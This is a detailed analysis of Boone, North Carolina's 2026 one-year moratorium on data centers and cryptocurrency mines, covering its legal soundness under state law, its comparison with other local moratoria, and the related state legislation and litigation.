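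Boone's moratorium also applies to data centers of any size, whereas Clay County's ban starts at 2 MW and Buncombe County's data center rules start at 5,000 square feet. This is useful in a temporary halt because a developer can't avoid it by splitting a project into small pieces. But any local firm that wants to build a modest computer room would have to wait or persuade the staff that the room was just part of an ordinary office. That restriction is tolerable for a year, but it would be a poor permanent rule.

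Boone's draft does not mention expansions. The moratorium in Clyde, in Haywood County, covers the "construction, establishment or expansion" of a data center, according to Smoky Mountain News. A company enlarging an existing facility in Boone could argue that the moratorium didn't apply, and the town could reply that building an addition is construction. Someone turning an empty warehouse into a data center would have a weaker argument, because that would establish a new use.

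The moratorium applies to "all property within the Town of Boone's jurisdiction." Boone has lost its extraterritorial jurisdiction, so this means land inside the town limits.

Two sections of the ordinance describe the end of the moratorium slightly differently. Section 1 ends it on March 22, 2027, or on "the adoption of new zoning regulations," whichever comes first. Read literally, that phrase would allow a new zoning rule about signs or parking to end the moratorium. The first of the two sections numbered 4 refers specifically to a UDO text amendment containing the standards the town is writing. A judge would probably read the two sections together and apply the narrower meaning, but the town could have avoided the ambiguity by using the same words in both.

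### The work plan

The ordinance sets out four stages of work, counted in months. Counting from March 23, 2026, they fall on these dates:

| Stage | Dates | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | March 23 to June 22, 2026 | Study the effects of data centers and cryptocurrency mines |
| Months 3–6 | May 23 to September 22, 2026 | Draft a UDO text amendment |
| Months 6–10 | August 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027 | Hold one or more public workshops with the council and the Planning Commission |
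| Months 11–12 | January 23 to March 22, 2027 | Hold the legislative hearing, receive the commission's comments and vote |

The stages overlap because the schedule counts months 3 and 6 twice. The study covers power, noise, water, heat, hazardous materials, electronic waste, used coolant and how well the facilities fit with surrounding land. Jobs and taxes are not on the list, although George told WHQR that officials would study both economic and environmental effects.

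The last stage leaves little room for delay. State law gives a planning board 30 days to comment on a zoning amendment before the council may vote without its comments. If the town sent the amendment to the commission at a hearing on January 25, 2027, the comment period would end on February 24, almost four weeks before the moratorium expires. If the hearing slipped to February 22, the comment period would end two days after the moratorium.

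If the moratorium ended before the council adopted new standards, a developer could file a complete application and have it reviewed under the old rules, even if the council changed them later.

### Boone and Gates County

Much of Boone's wording matches Gates County's *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers*. Gates, a rural county on the Virginia border at the opposite end of the state, adopted its one-year moratorium in December 2025 after its staff heard that developers were looking at the area, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*. Both ordinances call a moratorium a "reasonable and necessary measure" that gives staff time to study the issues and "engage with stakeholders," and include a four-stage work plan. Boone's staff probably adapted the Gates text, or both governments started from the same model.

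Boone made some changes to fit the town, adding liquid coolants to the list of concerns and replacing a reference to farm districts with one to Boone's topography and development patterns. It left out the statement that inquiries from developers had increased, because it had no inquiries to report.

Other changes made Boone's text less specific. Gates County's text lists the approvals being paused, covers alterations and expansions, and exempts houses and projects with earlier approvals. It also commits the county to consult local utility providers and the UNC School of Government. Boone's plan doesn't name anyone the town will consult. New River Light and Power would be the obvious choice because it would have to supply the electricity.

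### Testing the ordinance against state law

In 2005 the North Carolina General Assembly expressly authorized development moratoria and set rules for them, according to a 2023 summary by David Owens, a professor at the UNC School of Government. The current law, *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*, is mostly about procedure, which matters in a lawsuit because the local government has the burden of proving that it followed the rules.

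Boone met the rules on the hearing. For a moratorium of 61 days or more, a local government must publish notices in two successive weeks, the first between 10 and 25 days before the hearing. Boone's first notice appeared 12 days before. A town can skip the hearing only if there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety, which Boone did not claim.

The ordinance must also contain four statements when the council adopts it, so a town that leaves out a reason may not be able to add it later in court.

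#### The problem and the alternatives

The town must explain what problem makes a moratorium necessary, what alternatives it considered, and why they would not have been enough. Boone lists its concerns and explains that the UDO doesn't address them. That gap in the code existed whether or not anyone had applied, so Boone could point to it if a challenger objected that a town with no applicants has no problem to solve. Clyde also adopted a moratorium before anyone applied, as did Wendell, a town near Raleigh.

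The ordinance says little about alternatives to a moratorium. The only one it names is relying on Boone's existing rules and approval processes, which amounts to doing nothing. Gates also considered amending its zoning "on-the-spot," and explained that both alternatives lacked specific standards such as noise limits and setbacks. Boone still did better than Chatham County, whose ordinance, as quoted in Eco TIP West's complaint, states only that the county looked for alternatives and found none.

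Eco TIP West argues that Chatham could instead have changed how it approves data centers, which would have taken less time. In Boone, that might have meant requiring a special use permit, but the down-zoning law could make that unlawful without the landowners' consent. This was a good reason to reject the alternative, and Boone could have cited it.

#### The approvals the town is pausing

The town must also state which approvals it is pausing and how that will help. Boone refers to "any application" for the facilities it names instead of listing approvals by type. That wording should be broad enough to include zoning and building permits. The town explains the benefit in a single clause about giving staff and the Planning Commission time to study and draft.

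Gates County's longer list is clearer, but it includes rezoning requests, which state law may not allow a county to suspend. The law allows moratoria only on "development approvals," which it defines as administrative or quasi-judicial decisions, such as issuing a permit, and rezoning is a legislative decision. Boone loses nothing by leaving rezoning out, because its council can vote against any rezoning it dislikes.

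Small errors in a moratorium's main clause can lead to a lawsuit. Eco TIP West argues that Chatham's whole moratorium is void because its main clause paused the approval of "new zoning regulation" instead of development approvals. The title of Boone's ordinance refers loosely to "permitting," but its main clause is about applications, so the same argument would be much weaker there.

#### The end date and the reason for it

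The law requires an end date and a statement of why the moratorium needs to last that long. Boone's ordinance gives the date and says in one sentence that the duration is "reasonably necessary to address the identified problems." The same sentence appears in the Gates draft. It gives no reason why a year is necessary and is probably the weakest part of the ordinance.

The town's best defense would be the work plan, which shows how the town intends to use the twelve months. But the plan doesn't explain why public workshops need about five months, or why the study and drafting couldn't happen at the same time.

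Boone had better reasons for the moratorium than it stated in the ordinance. Its administration is small, and the February minutes list an interim town manager who was also the human resources director. The down-zoning law made drafting harder because staff had to work out which standards the town could lawfully adopt. Buncombe County, with many more planners, had taken a year and a half to write its rules. A paragraph on these points would have made the ordinance considerably easier to defend.

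#### The schedule of work

The last requirement is a list of what the town will do during the moratorium, and when. Boone's work plan clearly meets this requirement. But the town promises only to "endeavor" to follow a "general schedule," which gives staff some flexibility but could make it harder to show a court that the town needs the whole year.

### Projects the moratorium would not stop

State law exempts some projects from any moratorium unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. Adam Lovelady lists them in the UNC School of Government's *Hit the Pause Button*:

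- a project with a valid building permit
- a project for which the local government has accepted a special use permit application as complete
- a development in an approved site-specific vesting plan, which protects a particular project from later rule changes
- a development on which the owner has already spent substantial money in good-faith reliance on a valid approval
- a subdivision plat, or map of proposed lots, that the local government accepted for review before it called the hearing

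Boone's ordinance mentions none of these exemptions, but they apply anyway. Listing them would mainly have helped landowners and staff who read only the ordinance.

If a developer had filed a complete application before March 23, the town would have stopped processing it during the moratorium, and the developer could then have chosen between the old rules and the new ones. Developers had 26 days between the council's request and its vote to secure that choice. In Chatham County, Eco TIP West says it filed a site plan at 3:09 p.m. on the day the county adopted its moratorium. No one is known to have tried this in Boone, and a hurried application might have failed because only a complete one counts. Owens cites a 2022 Court of Appeals decision on that point from neighboring Ashe County.

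A landowner or developer harmed by the moratorium can ask a court to block it. The courts must hear these cases quickly and give them priority, including on appeal. Otherwise a one-year moratorium could run out before a judge ruled on it.

### Whether a moratorium can last longer than a year

In February, Virginia Roseman asked whether a moratorium could last longer than twelve months. The question came up again in April at Clyde's hearing, where several speakers wanted a moratorium of many years or a permanent one. Frank Lay, an attorney and the town's mayor pro tem, told them this wasn't possible. He said a year was "sort of the outside limit" when the purpose is research, and attributed the rule to the General Assembly and the courts.

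State law contains no such limit. It requires a duration that is "reasonable in light of the specific conditions" and no longer than the local government needs to resolve them. Depending on the work, that could be less than a year or more. The moratoria that North Carolina local governments have adopted vary widely, as the lists in *North Carolina Moratoria* and a roundup by WFAE show:

| Local government | Length of moratorium |
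|---|---|
| Brevard | 90 days |
| Charlotte | 150 days |
| Kings Mountain | 182 days |
| Raleigh | 6 months |
| Boone, Canton, Clyde, Apex and Chatham County | 12 months |
| Cary | 18 months |
| Surry County | 2 years |

The council in Cary, a large suburb of Raleigh, voted unanimously for an 18-month pause, according to Price (2026), in *Cary approves temporary pause on data center development*. Surry County, northeast of Boone on the Virginia border, began with a 60-day pause in June 2026. WFAE's *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium* reports that the commissioners then voted unanimously to extend it, and that the extension requires them to appoint a steering committee to research the issue. The county attorney, Howard Jones, called these "reasonable steps" on a complicated subject.

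Surry's vote shows that some officials and their lawyers don't think the law limits moratoriums to one year, but a court might still reject two years. Surry may also have made its position harder to defend by starting with 60 days, because the law is stricter about extensions than about first moratoriums.

The idea of a one-year limit may come from a 2002 US Supreme Court ruling on two moratoria that had together stopped building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. Landowners argued that any moratorium, however short, took their property without compensation. The court disagreed and upheld the moratoria, partly because two states had to agree on a complicated plan. But it said that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism."

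That remark is a warning and does not set a limit. Other courts have upheld long moratoria against constitutional challenges. Owens's summary includes a 21-month halt to building in a flood zone in Fargo, North Dakota, and a 31-month halt to new docks on an island in Washington State. But a California court found that a city had gone too far when it stopped people from building on their lots for 30 years.

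State law is therefore a bigger risk to a long moratorium than the Constitution. Under state law, a challenger only has to show that the town could have finished sooner, not that the delay destroyed the value of any land. Eco TIP West made this kind of argument when it claimed that 90 days would have been enough for Chatham County. Kings Mountain, west of Charlotte, planned five planning board meetings and a final hearing within its 182-day moratorium. In a 2008 School of Government survey, moratoria in North Carolina typically lasted six months.

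Some local governments have decided that even a short moratorium is too risky. WFAE reports that Sanford and Lee County, southwest of Raleigh, warned in a public notice that one would create a "legal quagmire."

One year was a defensible length for Boone's moratorium. It was twice the typical length in the 2008 survey, but the most common length among the state's recent data center moratoria. A two-year moratorium would have required a much better explanation than the single sentence the town wrote. The one-year length also made a lawsuit less attractive, since a case would take about as long as waiting for the moratorium to end.

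Boone could still try to extend the moratorium beyond March 22, 2027. It would have to show that it had taken all the "reasonable and feasible steps" in its work plan and that new facts justified more time. Falling behind schedule would probably not count as a new fact, but a major change in state law might. If the town never held a workshop, it would have trouble showing that it had followed its plan. The council would also need another advertised hearing and a new set of the four statements. Buncombe County extended its cryptocurrency moratorium in 2024.

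### Studying data centers or keeping them out

The ordinance presents the year as time to study data centers and write standards for them. George likewise told WHQR that the town wanted to understand the effects before developers approached it. But WataugaOnline reported that the mayor wanted time to develop "regulations and prohibitions" that would keep data centers out of Boone. The Appalachian used the same phrase and attributed the goal to the whole council.

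The draft supports only the milder version. It requires staff to write an amendment that deals with data centers "through supplemental standards," but does not commit the town to banning them. This matches Allison Meade's February advice that Boone could regulate data centers in the M-1 district but not remove them.

A mayor may favor a ban before the study is done, because changing a zoning code is a legislative decision and elected officials may campaign for the outcome they prefer. But when a board decides on an individual permit, its members must judge the evidence impartially. If Boone later required special use permits for data centers, a board member who had promised to keep them out might have to sit out the vote.

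George's stated aim creates a different legal problem. The length of a moratorium depends on the work the town needs to do, and a town can't easily justify a year spent preparing a ban it has no power to adopt. Eco TIP West made that argument against Chatham County. Boone could answer that its ordinance calls for standards, and that the mayor's remarks don't bind the five council members who voted for it. That answer would be more convincing if the town studied what kind of data center it could accept, such as a small one with dry cooling and quiet fans, as well as the harm a large one could do.

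## After the vote: the town, the county and the state, April to December 2026

By December 5, 2026, Boone's moratorium had been in effect for 257 days and had 107 left. The Town of Boone (2026) had planned to finish its study in June, draft a text amendment by September 22 and hold public workshops until January 22. It is unclear how much of this work the town has done, including whether staff have started or finished a draft for the council and whether the town has held a workshop.

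Boone could still adopt rules in time if it starts late. In 2023, Henderson County adopted standards 58 days after its pause began. But it did so before the down-zoning law existed, and Boone's staff have to check whether each setback or size limit would need landowners' consent. The Planning Commission also has 30 days to comment, so the town needs to send it a draft by about February 20 to be sure of a vote before the moratorium ends on March 22.

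The study stage ended on June 22. If staff finished the study on time, parts of it were soon out of date. On July 1, a drought led Boone to restrict water use. That was a better test of how the town could supply a data center in a dry summer than any figure for average use. Then the July budget law gave opponents three years to challenge the text of a zoning ordinance, so staff had a new reason to be careful with the draft.

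### The land outside the town limits

The moratorium applies to about 2% of Watauga County's land. A developer could find the same cool air and probably the same fiber lines just outside the town limits, and people in Boone might still hear the fans. The streams that feed the town's two older water intakes drain about 25 square miles, four times the area of Boone, so at least three-quarters of that land is outside the town's control. The newest intake, at Brownwood, is even farther away.

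Boone used to zone some of the land outside its limits through its extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ). Residents there could not vote for the council that zoned their land, which is the usual objection to ETJs. The General Assembly abolished Boone's ETJ in 2014. The town sued, and the state Supreme Court upheld the law in December 2016.

That decision left the county with a problem much like Boone's in 2026. Town zoning no longer applied in the former ETJ, and the county had to rely on its High Impact Land Use ordinance, which it had not written with that land in mind. The commissioners therefore paused high-impact development there while the planning board and staff reviewed the ordinance, according to Wood's *Commissioners Unanimously Approve HILU Recommendations Before Moratorium Expires*. The commissioners unanimously approved changes to it in March 2017, three days before the pause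 ended and less than three months after the court's ruling.

The 2017 changes suggest what a developer would face if the county added data centers to the ordinance. The developer would need a permit from the Board of Adjustment, which holds a hearing on the evidence. The county would post a notice on the property and mail one to the neighbors 25 days before the hearing, the earliest that state law allows. The permit would expire after two years unless the developer made reasonable progress. That could be an obstacle for a large data center, which may wait years to connect to the electric grid.

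The county may also have more legal freedom than the town. Its ordinance regulates particular uses and does not divide the land into districts, so the county could argue that the ordinance is not zoning and that the down-zoning law does not apply. A developer would reply that any rule about what people may build on their land is zoning. Even if the county won that argument, it might not be able to ban data centers outright, and McDowell County's manager thought a county could not.

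### The April 21 hearing

Mayor Dalton George had predicted in February that the county would probably follow if Boone acted, and at first it did. On March 23, the day of Boone's vote, the county commissioners approved a public hearing on a countywide moratorium, according to MountainTrue. The inventory *North Carolina Moratoria* reports that Jason Walker, the county's planning director, proposed a one-year pause and said Watauga lacked the power capacity for a large data center.

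The county commissioners could have staff prepare a moratorium, ask the county's planning board for recommendations, schedule work sessions or do something else, according to WataugaOnline. If they chose a moratorium, staff would write permanent rules with help from the utilities, two state environmental agencies, the UNC School of Government and the county attorney. Boone's work plan lists no outside experts, so the town could save some work by sharing the county's. It would also help if the two sets of rules matched, because a developer could avoid a stricter noise limit in Boone, for example, by building just outside town.

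MountainTrue campaigned for the countywide moratorium and urged residents to speak at the hearing. Most of its arguments were about water, power and noise, but it also warned that data centers can leave communities with "massive, outdated industrial structures within 10–15 years." North Carolina's record doesn't support that as a general rule. Thomae reported in June 2026 that at least 93 data centers were operating in the state, some of them more than a decade old. Google is still expanding in Lenoir, 19 years after it announced its data center there. The computers become obsolete, but an owner can replace them and keep the building and the grid connection. The warning fits cryptocurrency mines better, since they are much easier to move.

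The commissioners' decision after the hearing is not established. *North Carolina Moratoria* still listed the county's moratorium as pending on April 30, nine days later, and noted that the county's online archive of agendas and minutes contained nothing from 2026. The inventory also mentions an April 10 report by BPR, the public radio station for the mountains, that Watauga had already passed a moratorium. That was before the hearing, and BPR had probably confused the county with the town.

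If the commissioners adopted Walker's proposal that night, the county's moratorium will end around April 21, 2027, a month after Boone's. If they didn't, a developer could apply to the county while Boone was refusing applications. Unless the county has since changed its High Impact Land Use ordinance, that developer would face no rules written for data centers.

On the same day, Swain County's commissioners unanimously adopted a 12-month moratorium and created two committees of residents to guide the research and the new ordinance. Boone also planned to consult the public, but only after its staff had written a draft.

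### Senate Bill 730

State legislators spent the spring on much larger data centers than Boone is likely to attract. On June 3, 2026, the North Carolina House passed Senate Bill 730, which Wagner (2026), in *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill*, described as the state's most sweeping attempt so far to regulate data centers. Most of its data center rules cover only those with a peak monthly demand of 100 MW or more. For these, the text in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) would make the following changes:

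- The developer would have to submit a site assessment before a local government approved a rezoning, special use permit or building permit. It would have to cover noise at homes and schools within 500 feet of the property. The local government could also ask about water, air quality, heat, farmland, forest, parks and historic sites.
- State regulators could not allow evaporation as a primary way of removing heat.
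- The data center's contract with its electric utility would have to include minimum bills and protect other customers if the data center defaulted or left early.
- Local governments could not offer economic development incentives to attract the data center.
- The governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and most companies and citizens of those countries, could not acquire a significant interest in the data center or its land.

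A data center in Boone would probably never reach the bill's threshold, which is more than twice the peak demand of the town's electric utility, New River Light and Power (NRLP). The county staff's mid-size class ends at the same threshold, so the rules would not apply to nearly any data center the staff call small or mid-size. A developer could avoid the rules by stopping at 99 MW, but not by splitting a larger campus into several buildings, because the bill counts interconnected facilities as one data center.

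The bill would forbid governments and others with the power of eminent domain from using it to take land for a data center of any size. This would protect landowners in Boone, though nobody is known to have proposed taking land there.

#### What Boone could borrow from the bill

The bill's cooling rule is better written than a simple requirement for closed loops. It defines an evaporative system as one that "consumes water through evaporation as a primary method of heat rejection," which would cover a closed loop that ends in an evaporating tower. The word "primary" could still allow a system that uses dry coolers most of the year and evaporates a little water on hot days. Boone could use the same definition with a much lower threshold than "primary."

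The noise assessment would be less useful in the mountains, where neighbors can hear equipment from well over 500 feet away, as they did outside Murphy. Boone would do better to ask for predicted noise levels at the houses where people are likely to hear the equipment, including those on the hillsides above it.

The bill does not mention cryptocurrency mining. A large mine might count as a data center because its machines process data, but its owner could argue that a mine's purpose is not to store, retrieve or manage data. Boone's moratorium avoids this question by naming mines separately, and the town's permanent rules should do the same.

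#### Zoning, incentives and electric bills

The section on site assessments does not change "existing local zoning authority." Boone would keep its power to write standards, but it would not regain the authority that the down-zoning law took away.

The ban on incentives would also leave Boone free to return most of its tax revenue from a small data center to the developer, as Caldwell County and Lenoir agreed to do for Google's expansion. The council wouldn't need a state ban to refuse such a deal. A ban would matter more to a county competing for a very large project, because the developer could no longer use one North Carolina county's incentive offer to get a better one from another.

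An earlier House proposal would have required electricity contracts of at least 15 years. The version that passed is looser, requiring only a term long enough for the utility to recover its extra costs. It applies to public utilities, which under North Carolina law generally do not include cooperatives. Blue Ridge Energy, the cooperative that serves land outside Boone, might therefore not have to follow it, even for a 100 MW customer.

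#### What happened to the bill

The North Carolina House passed the bill 69-44, with only two Democrats joining the Republicans in favor. The data center rules had more Democratic support than the vote suggests. Skibell (2026), in *Stringent data center bill clears North Carolina state House*, reported that several Democrats supported requirements such as making large data centers cover their own costs. Most of them opposed the bill because of its other provisions, which would keep coal plants open until a utility obtained a key permit for a large nuclear plant and would order a study of the state's 2050 carbon-neutrality goal.

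The bill then went back to the Senate, which sent it to its rules committee. It remained there at the end of June, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear powered-data center legislation advances in N.C. House* (2026). It is unclear whether the Senate has acted since then. The House text gave regulators until September 1, 2026 to write the water rules, so if the bill is still in committee, it needs new dates. It also has little time left, because bills from the current legislature expire when a new one convenes in January 2027.

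The bill would also commission a study of how to keep large customers from raising everyone else's electric bills, including terms for a special rate. The study would be useful to NRLP's customers, but it would not be due until May 1, 2027, almost six weeks after Boone's moratorium ends, so the town can't count on it when writing its rules.

### A two-year statewide moratorium

Three representatives filed House Bill 1189 on April 30. It would have stopped state agencies and local governments from issuing permits for data centers of 100 MW or more from August 1, 2026, to August 1, 2028. Researchers would have had $200,000 and until December 1, 2027, to study data centers' effects on the grid, water, air, noise and property values.

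The bill seems to have stalled. The last action listed in the UNC School of Government's *DATACENTER TRANSPARENCY ACT* (2026) is the bill's referral to the House rules committee on May 5, and its planned start date passed in August. Even if the bill had become law, it would not have replaced Boone's moratorium, because it would have let a 5 MW or 50 MW center go ahead.

The bill is still a useful comparison for anyone who thinks a year is too long. Its sponsors wanted 16 months for the study alone and another eight for legislators to act on it. Boone gave itself three months to study most of the same effects, although a town can focus on the few kinds of data center that would fit within it.

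### The lawsuit against Chatham County

The most important legal test of a data center moratorium in North Carolina has been Eco TIP West's lawsuit against Chatham County. According to *North Carolina Moratoria*, the company asked the Chatham County Superior Court to declare the moratorium unlawful and to rule that its own 750 MW project was exempt.

The judge has exempted the company from the moratorium, but the exemption does not by itself strike down the moratorium for anyone else. It is unclear whether the judge also ruled on the moratorium itself or whether the county appealed.

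Whether the exemption matters for Boone depends on the judge's reasons. If it rests on facts specific to Eco TIP West's project, such as the money Eco TIP West said it had already spent and the county's written confirmation, it has little bearing on Boone, where no developer is known to have applied.

Boone would have more to worry about if the judge accepted the company's broader argument, that a county may not pause applications while it prepares a down-zoning. Even then, the ruling would not bind a judge in Watauga County, because one North Carolina trial court does not have to follow another, though a developer's lawyer would certainly quote it. A published ruling from the state Court of Appeals would bind every trial judge in the state. But Chatham's moratorium expires on February 11, 2027, and an appeals court might dismiss the case after that because there would be nothing left to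 decide.

If a binding ruling came, it would probably be too late to affect Boone's moratorium, which ends less than six weeks after Chatham's, but it could still affect the town's permanent rules. A decision on which standards count as down-zoning would help Boone's attorney much more than a decision on moratoria. It could also help a developer challenge the permanent rules.

### How moratoria spread across the state

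*North Carolina Moratoria* lists only five local governments that paused data centers before Boone: Gates County, Chatham County, Canton, Kings Mountain and Brevard. On November 2, the commissioners of Mooresville, a town north of Charlotte, unanimously adopted a 12-month pause. WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026) cites a count by the television station WJZY of 56 other municipalities with moratoria, for a total of 57. If that count covers only towns and cities, it includes about one in ten of those in the state, and counties with moratoria would add to the total.

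North Carolina had far fewer planned data centers than places with moratoria. Thomae found that companies had announced more than 20 new projects in the state between the start of 2025 and June 2026. Most places with moratoria, like Boone, therefore probably acted before anyone had announced a project there.

Carolina Journal's *local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* describes the result as "a growing patchwork of restrictions." Developers have to check the rules and end dates in each place, and a company in a hurry might choose another state. Boone adds little to that problem because so few large projects could fit there. But a town that refuses data centers pushes some of them toward places with fewer rules, where the neighbors may be just as unhappy about them.

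#### Moratoria that came after the projects

Rowan County, northeast of Charlotte, adopted a one-year moratorium on April 20 after residents objected to a project on Long Ferry Road. State law protects certain projects from a new moratorium, so the county's hearing notice exempted seven parcels belonging to EDC Charlotte LLC, and the vote could not stop work on them.

Charlotte also acted late. In the spring, Mayor Vi Lyles broke a tie to defeat a motion for a public hearing on data centers, saying the council needed research first, according to Inside Towers' *Opposition to Data Centers Intensifies in North Carolina*. Activists then knocked on doors near a data center that American Tower was already building on the city's east side. One activist told Thomae that many residents had not known about it. On June 8 the council voted unanimously for a 150-day pause.

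On October 26, ten days before the 150-day pause would have ended, the council extended it to October 18, 2027 at the latest, according to the City of Charlotte. The moratorium could now last 497 days, more than three times as long as the council first planned. Charlotte needed the extra time even though the World Resources Institute, a research organization, had worked with it on a report about the effects of data centers. Boone has a much smaller staff, so an extension there would not be surprising.

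#### Mountain governments

Several mountain governments adopted moratoria after Boone's. Perri reported that Jackson County's commissioners approved a one-year pause on August 18. It stops the county from issuing zoning, building and demolition permits for data centers. Without a demolition permit, a developer could not clear an old factory to make way for one. Like Gates County, Jackson also suspended rezonings for data centers, though state law may not allow that suspension.

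Highlands, a small resort town in Macon County, is the closest parallel to Boone. Mayor Patrick Taylor said the town had so little available land that a data center was unlikely, but he wanted the zoning code to keep one out anyway (Perri, 2026, *Highlands considers data center moratorium*). The town scheduled a hearing for August 20. Unlike in Watauga County, where the town acted first, Macon County had just adopted its own one-year pause, so anyone who wanted to build outside Highlands would already have to wait.

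Small size was also an argument in Davie County, southwest of Winston-Salem, which unanimously approved a one-year moratorium in the summer. Commissioner Mark Jones noted that Davie was one of the state's smallest counties, according to WFAE's *Davie County passes one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

#### Rules with and without a moratorium

McDowell County's commissioners unanimously adopted a shorter, six-month moratorium at a special meeting on August 31, The McDowell News reported. *McDowell commissioners hear concerns about data centers, get update on proposed rules* (Conley, 2026) reports that the planning board was still looking into water use and other effects eleven weeks later. The county has until about the end of February to draft rules, hold a hearing and vote, which is less time than Boone has.

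In late October, after hours of debate and a heated public comment period, commissioners in Davidson County, south of Winston-Salem, adopted stricter rules for data centers and rejected a moratorium (Laissle, 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*). A moratorium adds much less once new rules are in force, and a county without one doesn't have to defend it in court. But developers can apply under the old rules until the day of the vote. Boone could have done the same only by writing its standards quickly or accepting that risk.

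#### Whose rules come first

Many of the state's moratoria end within a few months of Boone's. The dates below come mostly from *North Carolina Moratoria* and a WFAE list. Some are approximate because they depend on when an ordinance took effect, and most of the moratoria could end sooner if the local government adopts its new rules early.

| Local government | End of moratorium |
|---|---|
| Gates County | about December 16, 2026 |
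| Wendell | December 31, 2026 |
| Chatham County | February 11, 2027 |
| Canton | about February 11, 2027 |
| McDowell County | about the end of February 2027 |
| Boone | March 22, 2027 |
| Raleigh | April 6, 2027 |
| Clyde | about April 16, 2027 |
| Swain County | about April 21, 2027 |
| Apex | April 27, 2027 |
| Durham County | May 2027 |
| Jackson County | August 18, 2027 |
| Charlotte | October 18, 2027, at the latest |

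Five of these governments are due to finish before Boone, so Boone's staff can read any rules they adopt. Gates County should finish first. Its work plan resembles Boone's, so it should have reached its final hearings by early December. Boone would still need to adapt the county's standards, because Gates is flat farm country and a setback that works on a large field could rule out every lot in a mountain town. Canton's rules may be more useful because Canton is also a small mountain town, although it has to plan for a former mill site and Boone has no similar site.
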